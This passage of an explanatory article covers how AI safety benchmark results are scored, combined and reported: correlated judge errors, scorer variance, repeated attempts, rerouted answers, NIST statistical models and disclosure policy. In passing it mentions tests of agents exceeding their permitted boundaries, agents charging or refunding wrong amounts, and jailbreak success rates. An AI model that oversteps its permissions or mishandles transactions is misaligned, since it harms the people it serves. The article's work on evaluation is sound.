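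Adding a second judge may help less than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same claims. If the two judges miss failures at rates m₁ and m₂, with a correlation of ρ between their misses, then the share of failures that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁)) √(m₂(1 − m₂)).

If two judges each missed 20% of failures and their errors were independent, 4% of failures would get past both. At a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' written verdicts, 8% would. Choosing models from different families didn't help much. In one set of tests, where the verdicts were read from the models' internal activity, using different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered the share of false claims both models accepted only from 9.8% to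 8.9%.

Of the four approaches, comparing suites with different mixtures is especially vulnerable to error if the suites use different scorers. Suppose that a model fails 2% of tasks in both English and Portuguese. Suite A is 80% English and has a perfect scorer, so its measured failure rate is 2%. Suite B is 80% Portuguese, and its scorer misses 20% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of successes, so its measured failure rate is 4.5%. Solving the two equations gives failure rates of about 1.2% in English and 5.4% in Portuguese, although the true rates are equal. If both suites used Suite B's scorer with the same error rates, the solution would correctly show equal rates, but at 4.5% instead of 2%.

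The bounds still hold for reported failures, but they may exclude the true rate because the missed failures could be in any subgroup. *Catching One in Five* (2026) concludes that even when a judge reports no failures, the result puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels. The judge in that study recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of failure in AI agents that handled customers' transactions, and it reported no failures in one set of conversations.

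Tomography can still recover the shape of the distribution of reported failures if the scoring errors are independent. If the scorer always misjudges a prompt in the same way, the error changes the total by a constant, which tomography can't assign to a group anyway. Repeated attempts show how reported failure rates are spread across tasks, but false alarms can badly distort this distribution. If each response has a 3% chance of a false alarm, a task that never fails has about a 95% chance of appearing to fail at least once in 100 attempts.

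*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within their permitted boundaries, shows how a report can handle judge errors. It counts the violations that software can verify directly, then reports the total twice, once with the judge's raw verdicts on the remaining cases and once with a correction based on a human audit of the judge. Readers can then see how much the result depends on the correction.

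### Swapping prompts and scorers

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) compared the effect of the scorer with that of the prompts. They took five benchmarks that base their harm categories on AI companies' usage policies and separated each into a set of prompts and a scorer. Thirteen open models each answered every prompt once, and all five scorers marked the same responses, so differences between scorers on the same prompts couldn't come from random variation in the models' answers.

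When Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed the scorer but kept the prompts the same, the share of responses marked unsafe had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points. When they changed the prompts but kept the scorer, it was 9.9 points. They call the comparison suggestive because changing the scorer caused more variation in only eight of the 13 models, and the statistical evidence for a difference was borderline (p = 0.05). They also can't say how much of the scorers' effect came from the judge model, the instructions or the threshold. Nine of the 13 models were modified versions of others, including three deliberately altered to suppress refusals.

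The scorer from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark marked 97% of responses to its own prompts as unsafe, while the other four scorers marked between 12% and 45% as unsafe for the same prompts. It was so severe that it was almost useless for distinguishing between models, so the researchers excluded it from comparisons that required this.

The study also found that categories with the same name may not measure the same thing. Different benchmarks ranked the 13 models similarly on fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but the correlation for privacy was only 0.29. For example, some privacy prompts ask how data breaches expose personal information, and scorers disagree about whether an explanation without practical instructions is harmful.

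This is a problem when combining benchmarks with different mixtures. If "privacy" has a different failure rate in each benchmark, the design matrix needs a separate privacy column for each one. A new benchmark then adds one equation and at least one unknown, so it doesn't help solve for the existing unknowns. The bounds still hold because they don't require a subgroup to have the same failure rate in two benchmarks.

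### Several attempts, thresholds and missing responses

Some evaluations count a task as failed if the model fails it at least once in several attempts. Suppose that a set has two equal groups, and that every task fails on 1% of attempts in group 1 and 20% in group 2. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% in group 1 and 1 − 0.80¹⁰ = 89.3% in group 2.

The average is 49%. But applying the same formula to the pooled single-attempt failure rate of 10.5% gives 1 − 0.895¹⁰ = 67%. The order of the calculations matters because additional attempts make little difference to a task that has almost certainly failed already.

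Scores with different numbers of attempts therefore can't share one linear system. Suppose a developer reports the single-attempt rate of 10.5% for the equal mixture, and a ten-attempt rate for a suite with 80% of its tasks from group 1. The second figure would be 25.5%. Treating both as ordinary pooled failure rates gives

0.5a + 0.5b = 10.5%
0.8a + 0.2b = 25.5%,

and the solution is a = 35.5% and b = −14.5%. The negative rate reveals the mistake here, but other figures could give a wrong answer that looks reasonable.

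A reader who knew that all tasks in each group were alike could recover the rates of 1% and 20% using the correct formula for ten attempts. If tasks within a group differ, the ten-attempt rate also depends on how failures are spread among them. For example, if a fifth of the tasks in group 2 always failed and the others never did, its ten-attempt rate would be 20% instead of 89.3%.

If every score uses ten attempts, the linear equations work again, but their solutions are ten-attempt failure rates. Bounds and comparisons between mixtures are still valid for these rates, and so is tomography if each replicate consists of ten attempts at every task. Scores with different numbers of attempts help recover the unlabelled distribution, because they depend on different moments of the histogram.

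False alarms are especially harmful under this scoring rule because each attempt is another chance for one. If 3% of safe responses cause a false alarm, a model that never fails will appear to fail 26% of tasks within ten attempts. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses to each prompt instead of stopping at the first.

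Thresholds are another obstacle to combining scores, because a pass rate based on a threshold can't be used in the same equations as an average rating. In the data that Stewart and colleagues used, two AI judges had rated each response on a five-point scale, and a response passed only if both gave it the top rating. If the scale is converted to run from 0 to 1, a group of responses that all score 0.75 has an average of 0.75 and a pass rate of zero. A group in which three-quarters of the responses score 1 and the rest score 0 has the same average but a pass rate of 75%.

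Changing the threshold for failure can also change the failure rate substantially. Wan and colleagues found a failure rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more on a five-point harm scale as failures, and 1.3% when they counted only the maximum score. The equations stay linear if all tasks share one threshold, but readers who combine reports need to check that the thresholds match.

Missing responses change the weights. Suppose a set has 900 English and 100 Portuguese tasks, with failure rates of 1% and 11%, and the scorer gives no valid result for half of the Portuguese responses. If the developer drops the responses without a valid result, Portuguese makes up 5.3% of the remaining responses instead of 10%. If the dropped responses fail at the same rate as the others, the pooled failure rate falls from 2% to about 1.5%. A reader who knew the English rate but still used a weight of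 10% would estimate the Portuguese rate at 6.3% instead of 11%.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also removed any item that every model passed or every model failed, because such items can't help compare models. But in a safety benchmark, removing tasks that models always fail would make the score look better than it should. If a report gives the number of dropped responses but not their subgroups, the reader can still calculate wider bounds by allowing for every way those responses might be split among the subgroups. Solving for exact rates from different mixtures requires the number dropped from each subgroup. With the other two approaches, the results describe only the tasks that remain.

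### When another model answers some of the tasks

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that screened every prompt for sensitive topics such as cybersecurity and biology. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Developers using the API received a refusal unless they chose to forward the prompt to Opus 4.8.

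Testers handled this differently. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, included Opus 4.8's answers in Fable 5's scores. This affected about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

A blended score limits the main model's own performance only to a range. Suppose that the classifiers reroute 35% of tasks and the blended pass rate is 70%, a made-up figure. If the other model passes all of its tasks, the main model passes

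(70% − 35%) / 65% = 54%

of the tasks that it answers itself. If the other model passes only one in seven of its tasks, the main model must pass all of its own. Its rate on its own tasks is therefore between 54% and 100%. If it had answered every task, its pass rate could have been anywhere from 35% to 100%, because nothing is known about how it would have handled the rerouted ones.

Two scores for the same responses can narrow the range. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, Vals AI reported that Fable 5 scored 93.18% with Opus 4.8's answers included and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. If both figures cover the same responses, Fable 5 itself answered 55.56% of all questions correctly, and Opus 4.8 supplied the other 37.62 percentage points. The rerouted share must then be between 37.62% and 44.44%. Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between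 89% and 100%, even though the lower of its two published scores placed it 94th.

The weights can be harder to determine than they seem. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, Fable 5 reportedly refused about 35% of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, 17.6% on those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the diverted tasks had a weight of 35%, the overall rate would have been 21.0%. The published rates imply a weight of about 15%, so the refusal rate is evidently not the weight given to diverted tasks in the score.

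Artificial Analysis reported that other models produced about 4% of the output tokens (pieces of text) in its test of the later Fable 5.1. A reader can't use this share as a weight either, because answers vary in length. Routing rules also differ between models. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, questions about biology and chemistry triggered rerouting in Fable 5 but don't in Claude Opus 5. Two models' scores on the same science test can therefore reflect different amounts of help from other models.

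If the routing rules stay fixed, all four approaches can still describe the combined system, which is what customers use. Only bounds still work for the main model alone when the scores are blended.

Comparing differently weighted reports becomes unreliable if a model's safeguards change between them. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later released it again with additional safeguards. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* compares the two releases on a two-part software engineering benchmark. The pass rate on integration tasks barely changed, from 61.3% to 59.3%, but the rate on diagnosing faults fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. A reader might combine the old release's equally weighted average, 65.5%, with the new release's score on a suite of 80% integration and 20% diagnosis tasks, which would be 57.5% at the new pass rates. Solving for the two pass rates as if they had not changed gives 52% for integration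 and 79% for diagnosis. The new release would then appear much better at diagnosis than at integration, when it is worse.

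## Which additional published figures would settle the question

Readers who combine scores from several reports have to guess what changed between the reports. They wouldn't have to guess if a developer published more figures from a single evaluation. The table lists possible disclosures, roughly from least to most detailed. All but the last also require the reader to trust the scorer.

| Published figures | What a reader can recover | Assumptions |
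|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate and number of tasks in each subgroup | A range for each subgroup's failure rate | None |
| Failures and number of tasks in each subgroup | Each subgroup's labelled failure rate in that run | None for the run itself |
| Variance of each subgroup's failures over repeated runs | How concentrated the failures are within each subgroup | Tasks fail independently |
| Variances and covariances of overlapping suite totals | The variance of each group's failures, but not its average | Groups fail independently |
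| Share of tasks that fail in every one of k attempts | The k-th moment of the unlabelled distribution | Attempts at a task are independent and equally risky |
| Anonymised results for every task and run | Everything above, and estimated rates for unnamed tasks | Enough runs of each task |
| Prompts, responses and scores | Estimated rates for named tasks, and the scorer's mistakes | Enough runs of each task |

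The second row makes the biggest difference for labelled failure rates. Suppose again that a model fails 20 of 400 tasks, 40 of which are in Portuguese. From these figures alone, the Portuguese failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. If the developer also reports that eight of the failures were in Portuguese, the rate is 20%, compared with 3.3% for the other tasks. This calculation works even if tasks fail together or some of them always fail.

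Counts are more useful than percentages, because a rate of 20% could mean one failure in five tasks or 200 in 1,000. If tasks belong to several categories, the developer should also give counts for each combination of categories. In the earlier example, which gave only separate totals for language and type of request, the failure rate for Portuguese requests about weapons could be anywhere from 0% to 20%.

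### Subgroups with few tasks

Exact counts still leave uncertainty about the underlying rate. If a model passes all 20 tasks in a subgroup, its true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, because a model that fails 14% of such tasks has about a 5% chance of passing 20 in a row. Lowering that limit to 1% requires 299 passes without a failure.

The developer could instead run the same 20 tasks 15 times. If the model passed every time, its average failure rate on those 20 tasks would be at most 1%, again at 95% confidence. But the upper limit for new requests of the same kind would still be about 14%. If the model always failed on 14% of such requests, a random selection of 20 would include none of them about 5% of the time, and repeating the selected tasks would not reveal them.

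Small subgroups can also appear to differ when they don't. Suppose a report covers 50 languages with 20 tasks each, and the model fails 5% of the time in every language. In a single run, about 18 languages would have no failures, and about four would have three or more, which is a measured failure rate of at least 15%. A reader might conclude that the model is safe in some languages and dangerous in others.

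### What repeated runs add

If the developer also publishes each subgroup's number of failures in every run, readers can see how concentrated the failures are. Suppose that the 40 Portuguese tasks average eight failures, with a standard deviation of 1. The earlier formula then gives

V = 0.2 × 0.8 − 1²/40 = 0.135,

which is 84% of the maximum. If you picked a Portuguese failure at random and reran its task, it would fail again 87.5% of the time, so the developer could remove most of the failures by fixing a few kinds of prompt.

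The covariance of overlapping totals is useful mainly when the developer withholds the subgroup counts. Even then, the two-suite example needed hundreds of runs, and the average failure rates remained unknown without further assumptions.

Subgroup counts from every run would also let readers use covariances to test whether the groups fail independently. In the tomography example, a correlation of only 0.2 between groups nearly doubled the estimate of group 1's failure rate. Detecting a correlation that small takes about 100 runs, because the standard error of the estimated correlation is roughly 1/√(R − 1) for R runs.

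Counts of tasks that fail on every attempt help identify the constant failures that tomography cannot assign to a group. In the earlier histogram A, 25 of 400 tasks each failed on 80% of runs, while in histogram B, 16 tasks always failed. After ten attempts, about three tasks would have failed every time under A, compared with 16 under B. After 20 attempts, there would usually be none under A and still 16 under B. If the developer gave this count for each subgroup, readers could also see which subgroups contained those tasks.

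### Anonymised results for every task

A developer could publish a table with a row for each task and a column for each run, identifying each task by a number instead of its prompt. For 400 tasks and five runs, the table would contain 2,000 pass or fail marks. Readers could calculate all the previous figures from it. If each row also included the task's language, type of request and source, they could calculate the failure rate for any combination of these.

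The table would be more useful if each task kept the same identifier from one report to the next. Readers could then see whether a new model had started to fail a particular task, even if improvements on other tasks left the pooled rate unchanged.

However, the table would not give precise rates for individual tasks. A task that passes five times out of five could have a failure rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence. Statistical models can make these estimates more precise by using the results for other tasks.

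### NIST's model of variation between and within questions

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, shows how such a model works on benchmark results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

An error bar can refer to what the report calls *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark, or to *generalised accuracy*, which is performance on all potential questions like them. In the example of 20 tasks each run 15 times without a failure, the 1% limit applied to benchmark accuracy and the 14% limit to generalised accuracy.

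According to NIST, the usual confidence interval, which is based on the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalised accuracy. It is too wide for benchmark accuracy because it includes uncertainty about which questions the designers chose. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

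Keller and colleagues use a *generalised linear mixed model*. In a simple model of this type, the probability pᵢ of a correct answer to question i satisfies

log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = a + bᵢ,

where a represents the AI model's ability and bᵢ how easy the question is. The values of bᵢ follow a bell-shaped distribution, and the analyst estimates its width from the data. This pulls the estimate for each question towards the average. A question that an AI model answers correctly five times out of five gets an estimate somewhat below 100%.

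The method also splits the variation in results into two parts. The *between-question* part reflects differences in performance across questions, and the *within-question* part reflects inconsistent answers to the same question. In terms of failure rates, the first is V and the second is p̄(1 − p̄) − V.

Keller and colleagues tested the approach on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The approach's estimates of generalised accuracy were close to simple averages but had narrower confidence intervals. It also estimated the difficulty of each question. In GPQA-Diamond, a science test, chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted which questions would be hard for them.

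Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard show that similar averages can come from different patterns of failure. "Penguins in a Table" has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether logical arguments are valid. A set of the tested models averaged about 83% on both. But compared with the logic questions, their answers to any one table question were more consistent, and their performance varied more between questions. In the most extreme case, a model would always fail the same 17% of the table questions, but would fail every logic question 17% of the time.

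Keller and colleagues could see this difference because they had the result for every question. A reader who has only the two averages of 83% can't fit the model. But a developer could fit it privately and publish the two parts of the variation for each subgroup. Outsiders could then see how concentrated the failures are without access to any per-task data. *HiBayES* (2025) offers a similar family of models that can also separate out variation between runs at different times.

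These estimates depend on the assumed shape of the distribution, and a smooth curve can miss a few exceptional tasks, as it did with Singh and Singh's arithmetic problems. NIST recommends that evaluators state their assumptions and notes that mixed models offer some ways to check them.

### Guidance on reporting

NIST has also drafted voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on running benchmarks and reporting the results. It released the draft in January 2026 with the announcement *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and accepted comments until March 31. No final version appears in NIST's list of updates from early December 2026.

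The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice and asks evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". Researchers at Princeton University quoted this advice in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) and asked NIST to also recommend that reports include how much each task's result varies between runs. They argue that developers can target a fixed set of failing tasks, but not failures that move unpredictably from task to task. In their own research, they ran each task five times.

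They also described a test of AI agents doing customer service in which the most common violation for every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount. This could be seen only in the transcripts, not in the final scores.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other groups asked for results broken down by people's characteristics instead of by task. Their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) lists race, sex, disability and other legally protected characteristics, for AI systems used in fields such as housing and employment. When NFHA tested whether language models steer home buyers by race, its staff had to check the raw data by hand to find errors that the automated scoring had missed.

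*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives related advice to independent evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. If a capability has several components, evaluators should measure them separately or make sure that the mixture doesn't distort the result. The guidance mostly concerns capability tests and excludes tests of safeguards against misuse.

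Reuel and colleagues built *Evaluation Cards*, online records of published results that give such detail a standard format. A card assigns each score to a five-level path, from a family of benchmarks down to a *split*, such as a subject or language, and the scoring rule. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is actually its accuracy on the advanced section of a test called MATH-500. The cards also draw on a database that can hold results for individual questions as well as averages.

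A card can't supply results that nobody published. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the one that controls how random the model's answers are. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. The cards show readers what is missing but set no minimum standard.

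### Legal duties to publish results

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps developers comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can comply in other ways, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026.

The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* covers the most capable models. Developers who follow it give the EU's AI Office a report with all the evaluation results relevant to serious risks, and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They need to publish only a summary with a high-level description of the results, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The chapter's quality standards for evaluations include reproducibility, but it does not require developers to publish results by subgroup, run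 or task.

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risks and their results. The law doesn't set a level of detail for the summary, so a developer could give only pooled rates. The summary also concerns risks such as mass-casualty weapons, so a hospital could not rely on it for the failure rate on ordinary requests in Portuguese.

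### Objections to fuller release

Subgroup counts and anonymised results contain no prompts that a model could learn, so the most familiar objection to publishing test questions, contamination, does not apply to them. A model trained on the questions, deliberately or by accident, may score higher than it would on unfamiliar ones. This is a strong reason to withhold prompts, and the International Network notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk.

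*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* also supports releasing the questions and responses whenever this is legal and ethical. Its public archive, OpenEval, contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. The paper argues that such data help researchers spot contaminated questions, and it proposes shared records of where each question has been used. Releasing questions makes sense for benchmarks that are already public, but the case is weaker for a private test because publishing its questions risks contaminating them.

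Some prompts are also dangerous to publish, because a jailbreak that works on every run can be used as instructions for misuse. Anonymised identifiers remove the instructions, but attackers can still use a subgroup's failure rate to decide where to concentrate. This information helps them more when failures are rare. When Anthropic reported that 24.4% of attacks on computer use succeeded within 15 attempts, it revealed a weakness that a persistent attacker would have found quickly anyway. If the only failures were in one narrow category and occurred once in 10,000 attempts, naming that category could save an attacker a lot of work. In that case, a developer could report a broader category or delay publication until it had fixed the problem.

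Detailed reporting might also encourage developers to optimise for the published categories. Developers can train on failed tasks whether or not they publish them, but publishing by category also lets them choose categories that hide a high failure rate. Eight failures in 40 Portuguese tasks would look alarming, but if the developer combined these tasks with 360 Spanish tasks that had four failures, the new category would have a failure rate of only 3%. Developers could prevent this by committing to the categories before the test.

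Cost is a weaker objection for results that already exist. Anthropic's test of harmful coding requests produced 610 results, which would fit in a small spreadsheet. Extra runs do cost money, and they compete with new tasks for the same budget. Suppose that a developer can afford 2,000 responses, and that failures are as concentrated as in histograms A and B:

| Design | Standard error of the failure rate for tasks of this kind |
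|---|---|
| 2,000 tasks, one run each | 0.49 points |
| 1,000 tasks, two runs each | 0.65 points |
| 400 tasks, five runs each | 0.99 points |

Using each run on a new task gives the most precise failure rate, but a single run per task can't show whether failures recur. Running each task twice would show this, with a modest loss of precision. These figures don't include the work of writing the additional tasks, which may be substantial for expert-designed attacks.

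If the company publishes anonymised identifiers without the prompts, nobody outside it can check what kind of request each task contains or whether the scorer judged the response correctly. An independent auditor with confidential access could read a random sample of responses and publish the scorer's miss and false alarm rates for each subgroup. Readers could then correct the reported failure rates, though they would have to trust the auditor. The hospital could get a failure rate for its own mixture of requests only if the auditor published enough detail or agreed to calculate it.

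Alternatively, an outside body could keep the test secret even from developers. NIST launched a programme of this kind, AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that it uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Developers can volunteer their models to be tested on questions they never see, which makes it harder to train for the test. Developers receive detailed results by subject area, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

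A body that runs its own secret tests could publish subgroup counts or anonymised results without the developer disclosing anything. However, NIST's programme is starting with quantum science, genomics and public-safety videos, so it does not yet replace developers' tests of harmful requests. NIST also warns that results from its first few datasets may not predict how models perform in other applications.
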